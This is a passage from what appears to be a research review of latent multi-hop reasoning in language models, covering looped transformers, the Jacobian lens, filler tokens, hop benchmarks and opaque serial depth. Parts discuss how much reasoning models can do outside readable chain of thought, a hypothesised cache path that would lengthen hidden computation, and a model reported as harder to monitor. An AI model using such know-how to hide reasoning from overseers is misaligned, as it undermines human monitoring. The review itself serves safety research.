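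The result agrees with Shi's finding that a fine-tuned model may hold the right entity in a form that the second hop cannot use. DiscoLoop builds the mixing step into the model, which gave near-perfect accuracy on both sets of entities. In ordinary language models with 440 million parameters, the average benchmark score rose only slightly, from 49.3 to 50.5.

### Ouro and the crossed query swap

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of pretrained looped language models that pass every token through the same layers four times. Ouro's weights are public, unlike those of GPT-6 Astra, which may also be looped. The paper reports that the Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. It attributes this to the models using knowledge better rather than storing more of it.

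*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* examined what the later loops add. Each prompt describes which of four people has which of four boxes and what color each box contains, then ends with a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" After one loop, both models answered almost every single-hop question correctly, but only 58% and 65% of the two-hop questions. After three loops, they answered 94% and 99.5% of the two-hop questions correctly.

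Inserting the attention queries from the last position in loop 3 into loop 1, each at the same layer and head, corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the models had got wrong after one loop and right after three. Queries from another question corrected only 24% and 21%, about what guessing among four colors would give.

The late queries might contain the answer itself or direct the model to the right box. To tell these apart, the study moved queries between two prompts about the same person. Suppose Bob has box D in the *donor* prompt, where the queries come from, and box A in the *recipient* prompt, which receives them. The contents are arranged so that each explanation predicts a different color:

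| What the model follows after the swap | Color it names | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's bridge entity | What box D contains in the recipient prompt | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| The donor's answer | What box D contains in the donor prompt | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| The line where the donor's answer stood | The color on that line of the recipient prompt | 26.2% | 34.8% |
| The recipient's own facts | What box A contains in the recipient prompt | 15.5% | 9.0% |

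Without a swap, the models named the first of these colors only about 10% of the time, so the late queries seem to direct the model to the donor's box much more often than they contain a finished answer.

Fewer than half of the predictions followed the bridge entity, so the study does not claim that the queries represent it in one uniform way. In the larger model, more than a third followed the line position instead. The experiment did not vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes, so it cannot fully separate "look in box D" from "look at the third line". It also inserted separate queries at every layer, so it does not show whether any single vector could pass on the result.

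On natural two-hop questions, the evidence that the queries carried a bridge entity disappeared. After a query swap, the larger model followed the donor's bridge entity on 27.7% of pairs, compared with 26.2% when the queries came from an unrelated question. Inserting late queries from the same question still corrected some of the larger model's errors, but did almost nothing for the smaller model. The two models are not independent tests, because Ouro's developers built the larger one by duplicating the smaller one's layers partway through training.

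### From symbolic facts to pretrained models

The symbolic experiments fit some results from pretrained models well. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could sometimes combine an invented first fact with a real second one, but not two invented facts. Similarly, the small models succeeded when the first fact was isolated but failed when the second was. This suggests that the Scala questions may have worked because the original training had already taught the model to use facts about Scala as second hops.

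But the small models learned from unusual data. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop training questions for every practiced fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on real facts, and in their setup, models trained at such low ratios do not learn to combine facts. Ordinary text probably combines most facts even less often, yet large pretrained models answer many two-hop questions without a chain of thought. These large models must have learned to do so partly in some other way.

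Repetition of names in training text may be one way that layers learn to take an intermediate result as input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) studies *identity bridges*, which are training examples that map an entity to itself. It proves that a simplified transformer can combine two facts if and only if its training includes such examples. They give the bridge entity, which links the two facts, a similar representation whether the model has just worked it out or is reading it as input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that large models learn to map entities to themselves during pretraining, because models trained only on single facts already associated the first entity with the final answer. This is suggestive, but models could also associate the two directly, without a bridge entity.

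Ye and colleagues call their findings "preliminary guidance" for large models, which seems right, because the small models do not show how often a model trained on ordinary text fails to use a bridge entity that it has found in time. Researchers could use an open model with published training data to test directly whether it fails more often on facts that never appear as a second hop in that data.

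## Representations that many parts of the model can read

A layer can use an intermediate result only if it has learned to read the result's form. Reading results would be easier if a model wrote many kinds of them in one common form. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that large language models do this with a small part of their internal information. They call the common form the *J-space*. It holds concepts that the model can put into words and reason with flexibly, while most processing happens outside it.

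*Global workspace theory* holds that specialized parts of the brain share information through a small common store. Representations that many parts of a language model can read have been compared to this store. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also used Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025.

### The Jacobian lens

To find the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues built the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Suppose we slightly change the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at position t and at later positions t′. For small changes,

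change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)] × change in h(ℓ, t)

The term in square brackets is a *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the earlier state on each entry of the final one.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the prompt is using the concept for. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers take an average:

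J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t, positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts

This gives one matrix for each layer. The lens then reads a hidden state h by computing

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here J(ℓ) translates the state into the form used by the final layer, "norm" is the model's usual final rescaling, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This produces a ranked list of words. The list is approximate because a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, while the lens applies it to the whole state.

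The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ), which amounts to assuming that every layer represents a concept in the same way. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a middle layer represents Texas as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the output matrix's vector for Texas is (0, 1). The logit lens compares (1, 0) directly with (0, 1) and gives Texas a score of 0. The J-lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so Texas scores 1.

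On a two-hop question with the bridge entity Mars and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments before 58% of the network's depth. The *tuned lens*, which fits a linear map to predict the model's output, showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward and mostly missed Mars.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains these differences in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of replies that Anthropic invited. A map fitted to predict the output also learns what later layers will probably compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, so those layers can compute little that is new. Averaging over later positions also helps, because a model retrieves basketball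 as soon as it processes "Michael Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

### How the lens defines the J-space

In each layer, every token has a *J-lens vector*, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token. There are more tokens than dimensions in the hidden state, so combinations of these vectors could produce almost any state. The J-space therefore includes only states that combine at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights.

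Gurnee and colleagues usually approximate a hidden state with at most 25 J-lens vectors (k ≤ 25). Beyond about 25, adding another vector to the approximation of a typical hidden state improves it no more than adding a random direction would. The J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, and it has meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

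### Swapping an intermediate concept

In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The exchange changes only two directions in the hidden state. With V for the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant",

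c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, extracts the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h. These two numbers form c, and σ swaps them. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

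Swapping an intermediate such as "spider" took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had worked out the answer. It is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", so that the swap inserts a new answer directly.

A further experiment tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. The researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all the intermediates. They split this direction into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. These are the results on 90 two-hop questions:

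| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. But holding the J-space part fixed also keeps the original concept there, and some of the drop may occur because that concept still supports the original answer.

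### One concept for several questions

If many computations read the same representation, one change to it should correctly change all their results. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The same swap, from the model's representation of France to that of China, changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and 12 swaps per question, or 192 trials in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps mostly failed when the J-lens had detected little of the original concept. They worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or represents those numbers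 differently from the words for them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the answers must all draw on one shared representation, since editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer. This is a good argument for the France example, but the 40% success rate suggests that sharing is much less reliable for some other concepts. The test shows that several computations can read the same representation, but because the prompts named the country or other concept, it doesn't show that they can all read a latent answer.

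The model's weights provide some further evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as they amplified random directions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copied J-space content between positions, the model could report a concept inserted into its hidden states only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not reduce this rate.

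In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues question how strongly this supports a common mechanism. The J-lens selects vectors that strongly affect the output, so we should expect them to have wide effects inside the model, but each could have those effects through a different mechanism. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are less certain that these form a unified system.

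### Information the model uses outside the J-space

A model can use information for one task without putting it in the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read passages with lines of similar length and either continued the text or answered a question about a line's length. The researchers also changed any count in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties, but only in the J-space.

| Task | Count visible through the J-lens | Effect of changing the count |
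|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, breaking lines at a suitable length | Almost never | None |
| State the number of characters | Sometimes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Most often | "F" becomes "S" |

The pattern held across 11 passages. The model needs the count to break lines correctly, so it must be present during all three tasks. But the count appears in the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it in another step.

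A representation can also appear in the J-space without the model using it. In eight passages that never named their language, the J-lens showed the language about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers replaced Spanish with French in the J-space, the model named French as the passage's language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

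### Suppressing the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed the hidden state's component along each. They left in place the ten words the model was most likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to state an answer. They did this over three ranges of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy suppression.

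Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under heavy suppression. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse on summarization, translation, analogies and sonnets, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K math problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out a chain of thought. This fits the idea that writing down an intermediate result reduces the need to hold it internally.

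The researchers interpret the pattern as a difference between flexible and automatic processing, but this doesn't fit every result. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Most of the tasks the model still did well on involve choosing an option or copying from a passage, while most of those it did worse on require new text. Suppression may therefore partly impair the model's ability to produce suitable words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still predicted most ordinary text well and wrote useful chains of thought.

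### A possible reason for missing the second hop

These experiments suggest that a model may find the bridge entity without representing it in the form that the second hop reads. For example, a probe might identify Texas from the hidden state even though the state contains too little of the J-space component that leads to Austin. This would resemble the broken read-write contract that Shi found after plain fine-tuning.

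Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation. The intact model nearly always answered their two-hop questions correctly, so the results show what successful reasoning depends on, not why reasoning fails. In the line-length experiment, the model moved the count into the J-space when a question required it. The researchers also do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

A direct test would use questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers correctly when asked about each fact separately. Researchers could select cases in which a probe finds the bridge entity but the J-lens does not, then add the entity's J-lens vector. If this corrected the answer, and adding a different entity's vector produced the answer for that entity, the way the model represented the bridge entity would be a good explanation for the failure.

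### What the lens can miss

A concept may be available to other computations even if it does not appear in the J-lens. The standard lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many bridge entities, such as John Lennon, have names longer than that. The researchers have extended the lens to phrases but think those methods need improvement. The lens also produces a list of words, which does not show how the concepts are related. For example, "Russ" and "Hay" could both appear without any indication that they are married.

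J-lens results also depend on which layers are read. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used 92 of Anthropic's multi-hop prompts. The J-lens showed the bridge entity in 41% of them in a band around layer 42, 25% in layers 28 to 42, and 59% in layers 42 to 56. A different tool, which writes descriptions of hidden states, named the bridge entity in 67% of the prompts from layer 42 alone. Some of those answers might be guesses based on other information about the question, but the result is still a reason not to treat a blank J-lens readout as proof that the entity is absent.

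Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the first third of the network lacks J-space content or whether their lens fails to read it. This matters for two-hop reasoning because Shi's inserted countries worked in Qwen2.5-7B at layers mostly in the first third. Later layers may have converted the inserted country into a J-space form, or the early layers may have a usable form that the lens can't read. Qwen2.5-7B may also differ from Claude.

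The boundary of the J-space depends on k, the number of J-lens vectors allowed, and the researchers call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary. They used 25 vectors to split the two-hop probes and 16 to split concepts in tests of verbal report. A larger k puts more of a hidden state inside the J-space, so a claim that a result lies outside it depends partly on k.

Averaging may also favor some kinds of concept. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the average emphasizes effects that vary slowly from one token to the next. So a bridge entity that matters only briefly could be harder to see. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the strongest effects occur mostly at short distances and at a few positions in the text. It treats the other effects as noise and proposes excluding them from the average.

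### Capacity and sudden entry

In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, find many similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace. But they doubt that the paper fully demonstrates *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also point out that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, and that a standard transformer lacks the brain's recurrent loops.

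Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response to early drafts of the commentary. In one, they mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the mixture, while layers from about 38% of the depth onward switched sharply to one country or the other. In another, the model read lists of unrelated words. At any one time, the J-lens showed only about six of the words already read across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The 25 active vectors may therefore often represent different aspects of the same few ideas.

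Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether these limits are similar to human ones. Either way, if the J-space has room for only a few unrelated ideas, other content could keep out the bridge entity needed for a two-hop question. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also representing another concept, but they did not test whether crowding causes two-hop failures.

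### Replications on open models

In the same commentary, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia report repeating some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors, and found that swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

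On two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity changed the answer, but swapping in the new answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. Swapping the country in Qwen may therefore work partly because the new country's representation includes some information about its capital. The replication supports using the lens as a tool, but it doesn't support the claim that Qwen reasons through the bridge entity.

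A forum post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the author fitted it on 150 sequences. This alone does not contradict the original paper, which also found the J-lens worse at predicting the model's output. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a second measure, where the theory behind the J-lens predicts it should do better. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller than Claude, so it may lack a comparable workspace.

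In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. They found workspace-like representations in both looped models, but the loops changed how these representations could be read and edited.

One of their prompts asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Ouro represented Italy in both the second and third loops, but the averaged linear map from one loop to the next did not preserve that representation. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back. Swaps had to be repeated in all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to restore the original concept.

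Huginn was not trained to make a prediction after every loop. It reported concepts it had computed itself in 98% of cases, but when researchers inserted a concept, it failed to report it in all 97 attempts. Adding a concept along its J-lens direction is therefore not always enough for the model to report it, and a repair that works in one architecture may fail in another.

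## How many unwritten steps current models can manage

A model can chain only a limited number of intermediate results without writing any down, however it represents them. In 2024, the best models often failed at two steps. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes complete six. But these counts mean little unless the test forces the model to take every step.

### What a fair test has to exclude

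Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could reach that answer without 1984, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States". It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of questions called SOCRATES to block both shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed three kinds of case:

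- To exclude memorized pairs, they searched 4.8 billion public documents, a stand-in for the models' secret training data. They dropped any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document.
- To exclude guesses, they dropped a question for any model that still answered correctly when "Scarlett Johansson" became "the person".
- To exclude written reasoning, they dropped replies that stated the bridge entity, such as "1984, United States", or listed several possible answers.

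The first filter left 7,232 questions. Their score, *latent composability*, is one minus the compositionality gap, with the shortcuts removed.

On questions with safeguards against shortcuts, GPT-4o scored 7.6% without a chain of thought and 92.8% with one. On a similar set without these safeguards, scores without a chain of thought were about three times as high on average. The celebrity questions Press and colleagues used to measure the original compositionality gap were also open to shortcuts. In 85% of them, the subject and the answer appear together in Dolma, which is just one public collection of training text.

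The 7.6% is an average over very different questions. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. The average mostly reflects the score for years, which are the bridge entity in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, while the country score comes from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues also found that a smaller model, Mistral 7B, formed a readable bridge entity more often for countries than for years. Many of the failures on years may therefore happen in the first hop, before the model has an intermediate result to use.

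Only OLMo 7B allowed an exact check for memorized pairs, because its developers published its training data in order. For 110 questions, OLMo at some point knew both facts and did not seem to be guessing. It combined the facts correctly in 13 of them, and in 12 of those it had learned the individual facts first. So a small model can combine facts it never saw together, but it rarely does.

### Chains that run through numbers

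Newer models do much better. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research with showing that recent commercial models can answer multi-hop questions without a chain of thought, and that meaningless extra tokens help them. Greenblatt published these tests around the start of 2026.

The questions use numbers as intermediate answers to avoid shortcuts. For example, in one question the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but a text about Tesla is unlikely to mention radon. Other questions use the number to pick a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. Some add a third hop to the state's flower or the winner's birthday. Each template has many possible answers,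 so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The Claude and Gemini figures include gains from extra tokens. Without those tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

That last drop is steeper than we would expect from errors adding up. If Gemini lost the same proportion of its correct answers with the fourth hop as with the third, it would get about 19% right (34% × 34 ÷ 60). The model may have run out of layers for another lookup, though the four-hop questions may also involve harder facts.

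Recall is part of the difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.5 could follow a longer chain when it did not have to retrieve the facts from memory. When the prompt listed the facts for every hop in tables and repeated the question, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of four-hop questions.

The Gemini figures carry an extra risk of error. Google does not let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the interface did not return.

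### How meaningless tokens can help

A *filler token* is a token with no content, such as a dot or the next number in a count from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. In 2023 tests, commercial models gained nothing from dots in place of a chain of thought, so models have only recently begun to benefit from filler tokens.

Filler tokens such as dots let a standard transformer do more work in parallel, but they cannot lengthen the chain of dependent computation. A path through 300 dots still has no more steps than the model has layers. Each dot gets its own pass through every layer, so the model can reread the question and look up different facts at different dots. Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed *before* the question did not help, which makes sense because those positions cannot attend to the question.

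They studied two large open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These are DeepSeek V3's scores:

| Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% | 24% |
| Give a letter from a recalled name | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

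One question requires adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). On such questions, the logit lens typically showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the lens still showed both numbers but not the sum, so the model had found the intermediate results but failed to add them.

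Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it stores at the filler positions. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, then copied the key-value cache at only the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the second question's possible answers, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The stored values therefore influence the answer but usually do not determine it, perhaps because the model can still read the original question.

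The location of the values matters too. In the task with two recalled facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

#### Decoding the filler without an answer key

The same study tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. The method applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. It then subtracts each token's average score across all the questions, to remove tokens that always score highly, and adds up the remaining scores.

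On the task with one recalled fact, the fact was among the top two decoded numbers for 84.8% of the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. Counting the top two is reasonable because the other one is often the given number or the total. On the task with two recalled facts, both were in the top two for only 35.2% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers, compared with 74.1% of Kimi K2's.

When another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpreted the top 50 tokens, the 35.2% rose to 82.3%. Most of that gain came from related words, such as the names of elements, since Sonnet reached only 36.4% from the numbers alone. The method works for results that have a name or a value, but it would miss computation that has no counterpart in the model's vocabulary. The researchers did not test a model that was trying to hide its reasoning.

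### GPT-6 Astra's longer chains

After Astra's release, Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. Many of the questions were newly invented, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface showed zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples from each model.

Four of the questions share an ending. The model has to identify the inventor whose name a capital city's airport bears, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the capital:

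| Description of the capital | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

In the step counts, each lookup is one step, and so is counting the letters. The last change replaces "Ulm" with a description that Astra can surely interpret, yet it lowers the score by 42 points. That looks more like a limit on the number of steps than a gap in knowledge. However, each row shows 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the table is weak evidence of how Astra would do on other six-step questions.

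Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Astra may have skipped steps on some questions, though Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of them. Neither model ever solved a cipher puzzle in the same set.

Nobody seems to have published comparable results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic released later in 2026.

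### No-CoT time horizons

Hop counts apply only to questions that divide neatly into hops. A *no-CoT time horizon* covers more kinds of task. It is the time a person takes to do tasks that a model answering immediately gets right half the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) applies this measure to Astra using 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*. The main estimate uses the 31 benchmarks with short answers. With t for the time a person needs, the fitted curve is equivalent to

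success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)^s)

where T is the time horizon and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Fitting the curve directly to Astra's scores gives T = 2.5 hours and s = 0.276. With these values, Astra's predicted success rate is 80% on one-minute tasks, which is plausible, but also 33% on tasks that take a person 32 hours. The data barely show where Astra starts to fail, because the benchmarks contain few long tasks and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them.

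To get a more sensible curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate from mathematics alone, 30 minutes, is within that range.

With one imaginary benchmark, the median estimate is 1.1 to 1.6 hours, depending on the length of its tasks. With 20, it is 13 to 28 minutes. The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore a judgment about how Astra would perform on tasks it hasn't been given.

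Astra's improvement over earlier models is clearer than the estimate of its horizon. *Think Fast* estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast was that horizons without a chain of thought could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Without a chain of thought, Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics, against 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 1%. It made no errors on a lookup task with up to ten hops. But it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 25%.

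Astra has a horizon of 20 minutes, but Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer the multi-hop questions it gets wrong in under two minutes. A model can do well on other tasks that take people longer by recalling something a person would have to work out, or by doing in parallel what a person does in sequence. A 20-minute horizon therefore does not mean that Astra can do 20 minutes of human step-by-step thinking in its hidden states.

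### Opaque serial depth

Time horizons and hop counts measure what a model achieves. *Opaque serial depth* measures how long a chain of dependent computation its design allows before a result has to pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by rewriting the model as a *circuit*, a network of simple operations that each take one or two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

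depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f, of the longest path

A model's opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between consecutive readable points. The definition limits size because a huge table of every possible input and its answer would otherwise make any function look shallow.

One example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and the hidden units then set any negative total to zero.

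- The first hidden layer multiplies the input and removes negatives: 2 operations.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs over two rounds, and removes negatives: 4 operations.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers over two rounds: 3 operations.

The total is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four units in a layer run in parallel, so a wider layer adds depth only through extra rounds of addition. If this network ran 100 times in a row and produced readable text after every run, its opaque serial depth would still be 9. If it instead passed unreadable numbers from one run to the next, the depth could reach 900.

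For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is now the number of tokens. Adding 300 filler tokens to a prompt of 1,000 raises the bound from about 4,450 to 4,453. Filler therefore adds much computation but almost no depth in a standard transformer.

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research propose a version that developers could report before training a model. Their main addition is a rule that output counts as readable only if its tokens have meanings that come from ordinary pretraining. A chain of thought that later becomes garbled still counts, because nobody could predict that. They also allow more powerful operations, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is only 1,954. Depths are comparable only if they were calculated with the same method.

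Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ tokens⌉ + 17)

Here width is the size of the hidden state, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Looping the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. Redwood Research estimates that depth without looping doubles only every three to four years, and it found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000.

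Greater depth does not always mean more reasoning. Most of the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and contains nothing learned in training. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the measure.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used *recurrent depth*, another name for looping, in Astra. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about rival companies copying the technique and taking it further.

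According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. This suggests that Astra loops some of its layers. As part of the same response, Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he promised more details of the design later.

Subramani's results are compatible with that statement, since going from two or three hops to four or five is roughly a doubling. Looping could also increase the number of hops without making the model deeper, by giving it another pass through the layers that store facts. Subramani suggests this as a reason for Astra's improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but Subramani thinks this doesn't explain how the model fits in the extra steps.

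A more worrying hypothesis is that Astra's first loop at each token can read what the last loop stored in the key-value cache at the previous token. With four loops, a hidden result could then follow the path

token 1, loop 4 → token 2, loop 1 → … → token 2, loop 4 → token 3, loop 1

Over 100 tokens, such a path could run through 400 loops, even though no single token gets more than four. The tokens could be meaningless. This design is possible, since the Huginn paper describes a cache that creates these paths by reusing its slots. There is no public evidence that Astra has such a cache, but Pachocki's statement is too vague to rule it out.

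Astra's gains from filler do not settle the question. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, which we might expect if filler added depth. But DeepSeek V3, which has no loops, gained 30 points from filler on the chain of equations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Redwood Research thinks greater depth could be an important reason but says the cause is unclear.

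### Which failures persist

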